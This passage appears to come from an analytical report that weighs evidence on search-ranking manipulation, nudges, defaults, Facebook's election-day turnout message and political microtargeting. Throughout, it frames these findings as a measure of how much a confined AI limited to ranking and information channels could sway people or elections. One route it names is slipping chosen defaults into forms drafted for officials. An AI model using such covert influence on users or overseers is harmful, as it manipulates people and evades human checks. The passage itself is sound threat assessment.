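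The experiments by Epstein's group cannot separate these. Every participant could open all 30 pages, but few people open nearly that many. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another paper from the group, participants in an ordinary biased search opened about four results on average. In the undisguised San Diego experiment, all six results on the first page favoured the same candidate, so someone who opened four of them would have read only pages favouring that candidate.

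Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to isolate the order effect by giving 364 people with mild opinions a first page of ten results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist. The order was nearly mixed for some people and moderately biased for others. In the most biased version, all five results for one side came first. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page and gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after.

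Most participants (70%) changed their answer by at least a point, but the average size of the change did not differ detectably between the three versions. A Bayesian analysis found the data about 8.6 times as likely if the ranking made no difference as if it did. Epstein has nonetheless listed this study as a replication of the search engine manipulation effect.

The null result is weaker than it looks, because the main test measured the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose that after a mixed ranking half the readers move up a point and half move down a point, while after a biased ranking everyone moves a point towards the favoured side. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, so the test would miss a very large effect. Draws and colleagues had preregistered the signed change as the outcome, but they switched to its absolute size because some rankings favoured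 one side and some the other, and the changes could have cancelled out. Counting movement towards the favoured side as positive would have prevented this while preserving the direction.

An exploratory analysis that kept the direction of change did find a difference. With the most biased rankings, people moved 0.50 points towards supporting the claim when the supporting results came first, and 0.17 points against it when the opposing results came first. The gap is about half a standard deviation, which is not small. When the order was nearly mixed, there was almost no gap (0.13 and 0.11 points, both towards support).

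Other exploratory results suggest that the gap came from which pages people opened more than from the order itself. When the supporting results came first, 74% of the results people clicked were supporting, compared with 32% when the opposing results came first. The more supporting pages people opened, the more supportive they became (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, which side ranked first made no detectable difference. However, that group is too small to rule out a moderate order effect, and people chose for themselves what to open.

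In the US-wide experiment, Gillard's average rating out of 10 fell from its level after people read a neutral biography of her. It fell by 0.3 points among people whose ranking favoured her, by 0.9 in the control group and by 2.2 among people whose ranking favoured Abbott. Since her rating fell even with the favourable ranking, that ranking seems to have helped her by keeping people from reading as much criticism of her. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites similar evidence that search results tilted towards a wrong answer made people less likely to answer factual questions correctly.

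If this is right, ranking works here largely by selecting what people read. Putting a page in 28th place has much the same effect as deleting it, so a rule that lets a confined AI reorder information but never remove it would give little protection when the list is long. The order would have less influence on someone who reads everything on a short list.

Trust in the ranking may still matter, since it affects how far down people look. Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich tested this in a study also included in the Senate testimony. Before searching for political candidates, participants looked up five simple facts. For some, the right answer was always in the top result, and for others it was never in the top two. VMP was then 34.6% in the first group and 17.1% in the second. However, the researchers compared only the 355 of 551 people who had answered all five questions correctly. This probably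 took more effort when the answers were further down, so the two groups may have differed in diligence as well as trust.

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, adding a biased answer box above a biased ranking reduced the number of results people opened by 21%. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The election-margin formula

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race as

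W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. They give an example with 80% of voters online, 10% of those undecided, and a VMP of 25%. W is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%.

Suppose an electorate of one million includes 80,000 undecided voters who are online. If they are evenly split, 40,000 lean towards the promoted candidate, and a VMP of 25% adds 10,000 more. The other candidate loses those 10,000 votes, so the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 2% of the electorate.

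Zweig objects that VMP combines the effects of two opposite manipulations, while a real manipulator would carry out only one. She is right that this makes VMP misleading as a share of voters, which is how Epstein and Robertson describe it when they introduce the formula. But the formula still works for two candidates who start with equal support. The combined VMP is a weighted average of the two candidates' figures, not their sum, and the doubling of the margin cancels out the halving of the group. However, the average can hide a large difference between the candidates, as in the US-wide experiment, where VMP was 54% for Gillard and 23% for Abbott.

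For three candidates, Epstein and Robertson say that W lies between 75% and 100% of the two-candidate value. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because they assume an even three-way split but still count half of the undecided voters as leaning towards the promoted candidate. Counting a third of them instead gives a lower limit of 50%.

The choice of VMP affects W the most. If 90% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, W is 3.3% with the VMP from the US-wide experiment, 1.0% with the 11.5% VMP for a single search about Trump and Clinton, and 2.0% with the 22.6% VMP after three searches.

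In an article for ProMarket, Epstein claims that Google alone has probably been determining the outcomes of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. According to the 2015 paper, nearly a quarter of national elections have margins under 3%. Overturning a 3% margin with the same shares of online and undecided voters would require a VMP of about 33%. The group's search experiments reached that level with unfamiliar foreign candidates, but not with Trump and Clinton or in India. The claim also requires Google's real results to favour one candidate consistently, which an experiment on a mock search engine cannot show.

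The formula depends on several other assumptions:

Biased search results may not reach everyone online. In the San Diego experiment, only 52% of participants said they had ever used a search engine to learn about political candidates, compared with 86% in the US-wide experiment.

Epstein and Robertson argue that a candidate cannot counter bias in the only search engine most people use, but the candidate can still reach voters through advertising, television and volunteers. The lower VMPs for familiar candidates already reflect what people had heard before the experiment, but not what they would hear between the search and the vote.

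Susceptibility varied among voters, and some in India shifted away from the candidate the rankings favoured. This variation could help a manipulator who can personalise rankings and identify the people most likely to respond. Such targeting could also make the manipulation harder to detect, because a regulator's own searches might look neutral.

The experiments do not show whether the effect lasts until election day. All of them measured it straight after the search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that it may be temporary. The 2016 experiment included three searches, but people voted again after each one, so it does not settle the question either. A search engine could partly compensate for a short-lived effect by biasing its results in the last few days of a campaign.

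Participants named a candidate because the researchers asked them to choose one, but these stated intentions may not become votes. Some undecided people never vote, and the petition experiments described earlier showed that changes in attitude are a poor guide to changes in action.

Suppose half the undecided voters search for the candidates and half the effect survives until they vote. The 1.0% margin from a single search about familiar candidates then falls to about 0.26%. That is slightly more than the 0.24% by which, according to Epstein and Robertson, the 2010 Australian election was won, but far too small to control a quarter of the world's elections.

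## Nudges: from published averages to government trials

A nudge changes how options are presented to people but leaves the options and their prices nearly unchanged. Examples include reordering a list, sending a reminder, simplifying a letter and pre-ticking a box on a form. An AI confined to ranking and information channels cannot pay or force anyone, so nudges are much of what it can use to influence people. The idea became popular in 2008 with the book *Nudge* by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, and by 2017 more than 200 government teams around the world were applying it. Researchers have tested nudges on millions of people making ordinary decisions, such as whether to save, get vaccinated or vote.

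### How the average fell

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants in total. It first reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (SD), later corrected to 0.43. If half of people would make a choice anyway, an effect of 0.43 SD raises that share by roughly 20 percentage points, which is a lot for a reminder or a redesigned form.

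They also found signs of publication bias and estimated that the average would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. They thought the data only partly supported severe bias, so they kept 0.43 as their headline figure.

Other researchers reanalysed the same data within months. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, put the average at 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

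Nobody can look up studies that were never published, so these methods infer them from the published ones. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Each study has an estimate and a standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to push the estimate. Small studies have large standard errors.
2. If researchers published everything, the small studies would scatter widely on both sides of the large ones, and small and large studies would agree on average.
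3. If disappointing results stay in a drawer, small studies reach print mainly when luck has made their estimates big. The low side of the scatter is then nearly empty, and the smallest studies report the largest effects.
4. The analyst estimates what the full set would have looked like. One method extends the trend to an imaginary study so large that its standard error is zero. Another estimates how much less often null results reach print, and gives extra weight to the ones that did. If a null result has a fifth of a positive result's chance of publication, each published null counts five times.

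The nudge studies fit this pattern. Studies with a standard error 0.1 larger reported effects about 0.21 larger on average. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, plotted the results by subject and found a "cliff" in four of the six areas, including food and finance, with many results just above zero and almost none below it.

Maier and colleagues ran many versions of both methods in step 4 and gave the most weight to those that best predicted the data. The corrected average was 0.00 for nudges that provide information, with strong evidence against any average effect, and 0.01 for reminders and other help with following through. It was 0.12 for changes to how the options are arranged, the group closest to ranking, but the interval, from 0 to 0.43, is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

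Their title is easy to misread as evidence against an effect. They found only a lack of evidence for one, because the data across all nudges were about equally likely whether or not the true average was zero. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the evidence slightly favoured an effect.

The corrections can also mislead, because small studies can have larger effects for reasons other than bias. A researcher who talks to every participant in person cannot reach ten thousand of them, and talking to people may work better than sending a letter. A method that extends the trend in effect size to very large studies would treat this difference as bias.

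In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to get people to save energy, recycle and so on without paying them. The average improvement was 0.09 SD before correction and zero after it, with very strong evidence for zero. But nearly all the weight in the corrected average had gone to one model of the trend between effect and standard error. When they left out that type of model, the average was 0.06 SD and the evidence was inconclusive.

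### Whether an average means anything

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the research-methods blog Data Colada, rejected both the 0.43 and the corrected figures. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories. The largest effect on food choices, 3.08 SD, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. The scientist who ran that study told them it involved no nudging. The most negative effect, −0.24, came from an online survey in which a menu put its vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Averaging the two gives 1.42, which would not help someone plan a menu.

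They compare this with averaging the heights of one structure two storeys high and another two metres high, which gives "two" with no meaningful unit. They also doubt the corrected figures, since an average of zero would require some nudges to backfire enough to cancel out the ones that plainly work.

Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that the studies differed greatly, and said that with hindsight they would have put "no overall evidence" in their title. But they argued that the average still helps readers judge how far to trust a single surprising result. The largest effect of a reminder, 1.18 SD, came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed, and was based on 20 white students in a study that found no effect overall. Someone who knows how reminders usually perform should expect a much smaller effect, and their model reduces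 the estimate to 0.07.

This seems right for the teenagers but is less convincing for the pasta, because we can predict that people eat more when they are served more without knowing the average effect of a nudge.

Maier and colleagues also estimated that only 21.5% of the nudges in the academic literature have a true effect above 0.3 SD. They modeled true effects as a bell curve with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32. On that curve, about 45% of nudges would push people the wrong way.

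*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 reassessment from Replication Index, focuses on this implication. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. Researchers may have hidden a great many backfires, or backfires may be rare, with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot. The published data look the same in both cases, so the near-zero average depends on assuming that effects follow a symmetrical curve.

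The reassessment then averages only the positive half of each fitted curve, and gets 0.26 SD from the method Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 SD from one like a method Szaszi and colleagues used. These numbers are less encouraging than they look, because any bell curve centred near zero has a positive half, and the average of that half mostly reflects how wide the curve is. So 0.26 is roughly how well a nudge works given that it works, which helps only someone who can predict which nudges will work, or who can test many and keep the ones that do. A large platform can easily run that many tests.

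*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials in health, finance and sustainability. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 SD after correction, with a fairly narrow interval (0.04 to 0.08). The trials included financial incentives as well as nudges, so 0.06 may overstate the effect of nudges alone.

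### Two nudge units with complete records

The best way to deal with missing studies is to use a complete record of trials. Two American nudge units kept a record of every trial they ran from 2015 to 2019: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mostly with cities. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared these trials with published academic ones in *RCTs to Scale*. They included only randomised trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got a vaccine or paid a fine on time.

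| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Typical (median) number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 pp | 0.8 pp |
| Share who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 percentage points to selective publication, which small samples made worse. As in the petition example earlier, a small trial of a weak nudge can reach significance only by overestimating the effect. The 2020 working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* estimated that academic trials without a significant result were about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as those with one.

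Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Academic expertise does not seem to explain any of the gap, because the units' trials that included university researchers averaged 1.0 points, while the city trials, with no university researchers, averaged 1.7.

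Part of the 8.7-point average came from errors. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) traced the three largest effects to one experiment in a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee told shoppers about the organic bananas. Telling them that organic bananas cost no more than others supposedly raised the organic share of sales from 25% to 76%. But the comparison group was the previous week's customers, so shoppers weren't randomly assigned. DellaVigna and Linos checked the largest half of the academic effects, dropped the faulty ones, and got a new average of 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

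A rise of 1.4 percentage points from 17.2% is about 0.04 standard deviations, the same as the corrected average that Maier and colleagues calculated from quite different studies. The match to two decimals is luck, since the two sets contain different mixes of nudges. But their correction, which relies on inferring missing studies, is more believable because a record with no missing studies also shows a small effect.

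The 1.4 points is an average over everything the units tried, and an agency can improve on it by keeping the best version from each trial. The units could also rarely change what happened to people who did nothing, which is often the most powerful nudge. Still, one or two percentage points is a sensible first guess for an ordinary message to a large population. Experts tend to guess higher. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the units' results, the median was 4 points, though people who ran nudges for a living said about 2.

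### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Szaszi and colleagues doubt that nudges have large and consistent effects, but they make an exception for defaults. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, defaults had an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations before any correction for publication bias. The usual example is organ donation. In European countries that register everyone as a donor unless they object, registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher than in countries where people have to sign up. The countries differ in other ways too, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the default.

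Most messages lose people at each step between exposure and action, but a default still takes effect when people do nothing. Someone who never opens the letter, or means to deal with it next month, gets the outcome the designer chose without being persuaded. Some people may also take the default as a recommendation, but it works even on those who never notice it.

Defaults are weaker when people notice them and care about the choice. Data Colada describes an experiment in which economists registering for a conference could pay a fee to offset the carbon from their flights. 39% paid when they had to opt in, and 44% paid when they had to opt out. A 2026 review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, and that telling people about the nudge makes no difference.

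The best-studied default is automatic enrolment in workplace pensions. Early studies found that it greatly increased the share of employees saving, but much of this increase came from enrolling people who would have joined later on their own. In a graph from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of workers hired before automatic enrolment were in the plan after one month, and about 80% were in it after 20 months.

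In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues, several of whom had done the early research, measured how much extra money people end up with. They studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. Each firm applied the change only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

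Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added 0.2%. Averaged over all nine firms, the effect was 77% smaller than the early methods would have implied (0.6% of income instead of 2.6%). Choi and colleagues give four reasons:

- Employees without the default raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap.
- Many people opted out of the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first one, and 29% the third.
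- Many left their jobs before they had a right to all of their employer's contributions.
- People who left took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

Nine firms is a small sample, and employees elsewhere seem to accept the increases more often. When Choi and colleagues assumed a higher acceptance rate, the average effect at the firms with automatic increases rose by only 0.4% of income. So the default had a large effect on the first decision, but employees later made many more decisions about the same money.

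A system that only ranks or informs cannot set a default of this kind, because whoever runs the payroll or the donor register controls what happens when nobody acts. The top search result is not a default in this sense, since people still have to click on it.

An AI confined to ranking and information channels can set defaults for attention. Autoplay on a video site determines what an idle viewer watches next, and an AI summary is the answer a hurried searcher gets without clicking. To set a default for money or organ donation, the AI would need someone to adopt its suggestion, such as an official who asks it to draft an enrolment form and does not think about which box it has ticked. One careless official might be enough to change the savings of thousands of employees who never read anything the AI wrote. The large effects of defaults are therefore a good reason to check an AI's drafts of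 forms and rules, though they are a poor guide to how much it could influence the people who read its output.

### Facebook's election-day message

Facebook tested a nudge on about 61 million users on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly assigned every American adult who opened the site that day to one of three groups. Two groups saw a box at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote and included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and a count of users who had clicked it. For one of the two, the box also showed the profile pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button.

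| Group | Users | Clicked "I Voted" | Turnout compared with no message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message with friends' faces | 60,055,176 | 20.04% | +0.39 pp |
| Plain message | 611,044 | 17.96% | 0.00 pp |
| No message | 613,096 | no button | – |

People can click "I Voted" without voting, so Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted. The faces raised clicks by 2.1 percentage points but turnout by only 0.39 (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72). As in earlier cases, an easy action on a screen changed much more than the behaviour it was supposed to represent.

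The plain message had no detectable effect on turnout. That result is weak on its own, because the two smaller groups had few people and the interval, about −0.55 to +0.55, is wide enough to include the effect of the faces. The direct comparison of the two messages is better evidence. Turnout was 0.39 points higher with the faces than without them, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). So knowing that friends had voted seems to have mattered more than the reminder or the polling-place link.

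Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. They attribute only about 60,000 of these to the message's direct effect on the people who saw it, and the rest to influence from close friends. An increase of 0.39 points among 6.3 million matched users is about 25,000 votes. The records covered states with about 40% of registered voters, so the national figure is around 60,000. This counts only users whose names and birthdates could be matched to a record, so the true number could be higher.

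The other 280,000 votes are less certain. They come from an estimate that a person became 0.22 points more likely to vote for each close friend who saw the message with faces. Reshuffling the data at random gave values from −0.18 to +0.17, so the estimate is only a little outside the range that chance would produce. Bond and colleagues defined "close" as the 20% of friendships with the most interaction on the site, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Other friends had no detectable effect on turnout. If the estimate is right, most of the message's effect came from people influencing each other, perhaps partly in person.

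Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, when nearly everyone was already hearing appeals to vote. They separately varied the box at the top of the page and the stories in the feed about friends who had voted, then matched about 15 million users to voting records.

Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both the box and the stories and 73.91% among people assigned to neither. The 0.17-point difference was not statistically significant (interval −0.05 to 0.40). When Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, which makes the estimate more precise, the difference was 0.24 points (interval 0.03 to 0.44). They could not detect an effect of the box or the stories separately. They estimated about 270,000 extra votes in total, again counting close friends, with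 90,000 of them direct.

The two experiments agree reasonably well, and together they make it more likely than not that there is a small real effect. The 2010 effect is about 0.01 standard deviations, which would be rounded to almost nothing in a meta-analysis. It added tens of thousands of votes because Facebook could show the message to 60 million people in a day at hardly any cost.

Facebook showed the message to supporters of all parties, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to change who won. A platform could help one party by showing the message only to that party's supporters. Among a million users split evenly between two parties, raising turnout by 0.39 percentage points in one party's half would add about 1,950 votes, or a margin of 0.2%. The effect on users' friends would add to this, though some friends would vote for the other party. The margin is close to the 0.26% estimated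 earlier for a single biased search about familiar candidates, but here the platform does not have to change anyone's mind about a candidate. As Bond and colleagues point out, George Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

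## Targeted advertising: from Cambridge Analytica to the 2020 ad-removal experiment

A platform can favour one party by choosing who sees a reminder to vote. Political advertisers also choose what each group sees, and this is called microtargeting when they use data about individuals to do it. Cambridge Analytica, a brand of the British political consultancy SCL, made the practice notorious. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed publicly that it could win voters over by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, as *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts. The company folded in 2018, after several countries opened investigations.

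### What investigators found at Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data came from a personality quiz app made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used the app, but it could also collect their friends' data, so it reached up to 87 million people. Kogan's firm then supplied SCL with data on about 30 million American voters.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the company's computers and tried to reconstruct its methods. SCL had advertised that it held over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) said SCL may have exaggerated and listed some of the data sets it held in 2015. At most 30 million people could have appeared in all of those data sets, and each would have had about 4,100 data points. Only ten of those points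 came from personality inventories, and most of the rest were consumer data that SCL had bought.

SCL's staff analysed the data mainly with free, widely used software. Their models had some success predicting the traits of people in the training data, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some employees doubted the predictions and worried about the company's public claims.

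The ICO also found that SCL had no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, apart from early enquiries and a limited analysis of one party's membership data. The official Leave campaign used a Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, that had also worked for SCL, which may be why people often connect SCL with the referendum. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 US presidential campaign, but could not establish which data or for what purpose. It was enforcing privacy law and did not try to measure whether the advertising changed any votes.

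### Ads matched to personality

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who pioneered many of the techniques for inferring personality from Facebook data, believed that such targeting worked and told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that his team's latest research confirmed it. In that research, published as *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people.

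Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used the pages people had "liked" to infer it. In an older database of personality tests, fans of the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. For a beauty retailer, the researchers wrote one set of ads for introverted women and another for extraverted women, and showed both sets to both audiences. They did the same for a crossword app, using openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. For a puzzle game whose likely players were mostly introverts, they compared the company's usual slogan with a calmer one.

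| Product | Ad | People reached | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty products | Matched | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15 |
| Beauty products | Mismatched | 1,553,488 | 152 | 10 |
| Crossword app | Matched | 47,487 | 314 | 661 |
| Crossword app | Mismatched | 36,689 | 186 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Tailored | 209,480 | 784 | 374 |
| Puzzle game | Standard | 324,770 | 1,053 | 324 |

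Matched beauty ads produced 54% more purchases than mismatched ones, the result people usually quote, but almost none of the women who saw either kind bought anything. The retailer had to show about 19,000 women a matched ad instead of a mismatched one to gain one extra purchase, an effect of about 0.005 SD. The difference still mattered to the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising per sale with matched ads and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

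A comparison with mismatched ads also makes tailoring look more effective than it is, because an advertiser who knew nothing about personality would use a single good ad for everyone. In the crossword campaign, the whole gain came from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched ad (0.54%) than the matched one (0.48%), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Only the puzzle game campaign used an ordinary ad for comparison, and it had the smallest relative gain, 15%.

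### Who saw which ad

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online experiments and advertising, objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to ads. Matz's team chose the audiences, but Facebook's software determined which members of an audience saw which ad. The software runs an auction for every ad slot and ranks the competing ads partly by how likely the user is to respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

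Suppose half of an audience are keen online shoppers who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and the other half buy at a rate of 5 per 100,000. Both rates stay the same whichever ad people see. If keen shoppers make up two-thirds of the people who see one ad and one-third of those who see the other, the first ad will get 15 purchases per 100,000 people and the second will get 10. This matches the gap in the beauty campaign, even though personality matching has no effect in this example.

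This could explain the whole result only if Facebook sent the matched ad to the keener shoppers in both audiences. It isn't obvious that it would, and the results held after an adjustment for age. But the ads don't seem to have been distributed at random, since among people low in openness, the matched crossword ad reached 18,210 and the mismatched one only 8,926.

Gordon later helped measure how common the problem is. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared versions of a campaign on Meta's platforms. They checked whether the people who saw each version were alike in age, activity and dozens of other measures. In 22% of these comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests that had a control group who could not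 see the ads, the figure was 0.16%. Most of the researchers work for Meta, but the finding about version tests is unfavorable to its tools.

Burtch and colleagues point out that advertisers may not mind, because they want to know how an ad and its delivery perform together. That combined effect also matters for judging how much power a ranking channel has, since deciding who sees what is part of that power. But comparing two versions doesn't measure the power. If the software is good at finding people who were about to buy anyway, an ad can look very successful without changing what anyone does. Detecting this requires a control group that sees no ads.

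### Whether tailoring beats one good message

The gain from microtargeting depends on how differently people respond to the same messages. Imagine two messages that raise support for a policy by these amounts in two equally large groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message A | 4 pp | 2 pp | 3 pp |
| Message B | 1 pp | 3 pp | 2 pp |

Sending message A to everyone gains 3 points. Sending each group its better message gains 3.5, assuming the campaign knows who belongs in which group. If it puts a third of people in the wrong group, the gain falls to about 2.8 points, less than it would get by sending everyone message A. A company with mediocre predictions of personality could easily be in this position.

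Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) combined 59 survey experiments on political ads and found small effects that varied little with the message, the sender or the audience. If they are right, even perfect knowledge of the audience would not help a campaign much.

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested microtargeting in 2023 with ads about US policy issues. They showed the ads to one group of people, used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on whom, and tested the predictions on another group. When all the ads concerned the same policy, the targeted ones were on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." That understates the 70% advantage, but choosing ads by one characteristic,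 such as party, worked as well as combining several, which casts doubt on the value of selling campaigns 5,000 data points per voter.

A language model can write a new message for every reader instead of choosing among ready-made ads. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people, either tailored to what they had said about themselves or untailored. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

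*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals written for a different kind of person than the recipient did worst in both, which fits the example above.

Some of the evidence in favour of tailoring comes from asking people how persuasive they find an ad. Participants in earlier research rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their personality, and the experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* suggest that a warning does not remove this preference. But people may rate an ad highly without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats ratings and changes of mind as separate outcomes. It also cites some large studies that found little benefit from microtargeting over a strong generic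 prompt.

All of these tests tailored a single message. A chatbot can also adapt as a conversation goes on, which a later section covers.

### Removing political ads in 2020

A campaign shows people many ads over several weeks, so effects too small to detect for one ad might add up. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested this by removing the ads. They worked with Meta, which also took part in the feed experiments described in the next section. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

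The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a random subset of them and replaced those ads with others. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about political ads. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, but half saw about nine or fewer.

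Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes, which included political knowledge, polarization, belief that elections are fair, participation, opinion of Donald Trump and turnout. For most of the attitudes, the 95% confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 SD. By one estimate, affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the ads could have added at most about two years' worth of that growth.

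The estimates for voting are less precise. Allcott and colleagues scored each participant as +1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 otherwise, so the average score is Trump's lead among participants. The study could not exclude a change of up to 2.7 percentage points in that lead, and several states were decided by less. The interval for the ads' estimated effect on Facebook users' turnout, based on public voting records, runs from −3.2 to +1.3 points. Facebook's own election-day message in 2010 raised turnout by 0.39 points, an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

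#### Ads aimed with the advertiser's own data

Another randomly chosen group of Facebook users lost only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data. Those ads went to people on a campaign's contact lists, visitors to its website, and "lookalikes", whom Facebook's software classed as similar. Removing them cut presidential ads, narrowly defined, by 90%. Some other political ads took their place, leaving about 10 a week.

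In this group, Trump's lead was 2.7 points higher than in the control group, as if the targeted ads had been helping Biden. The result is significant on its own (p = 0.007), but it was one of 27 tests, covering nine outcomes and three comparisons with control groups. If the tests were independent, at least one result this extreme would turn up by chance about one time in six. Removing all political ads, including these, did not have the same effect. People's opinions of Trump did not change either. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the result was probably a fluke, which seems right.

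### Supporters, donors and undecided voters

Only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw in the experiment were meant to persuade voters. Another 46% were meant to raise money, and most of the rest to collect contact details or sell merchandise. The ads also went mainly to people who already agreed with them. Of the presidential ads that partisans saw, 81% to 89% favoured their own party, depending on the definition. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

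Campaigns had good reasons to aim ads at their own supporters. A supporter may donate today, and the money pays for more ads, while nobody knows whether an undecided voter will be persuaded. Most people on a campaign's contact list have presumably already shown interest in the campaign. Facebook's auction also steers ads towards supporters, because it favours ads that the user is likely to respond to.

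The null result is therefore weaker evidence about persuasion than it first appears. Under the broader definition of a presidential ad, the average user saw only about four a week that were meant to persuade, and some of those went to people who were already persuaded. The experiment measured the effect of the ads campaigns bought, which is what matters for judging the 2020 election. But a system that controlled the whole feed, and whose goal was to change votes rather than raise money, would use the feed differently.

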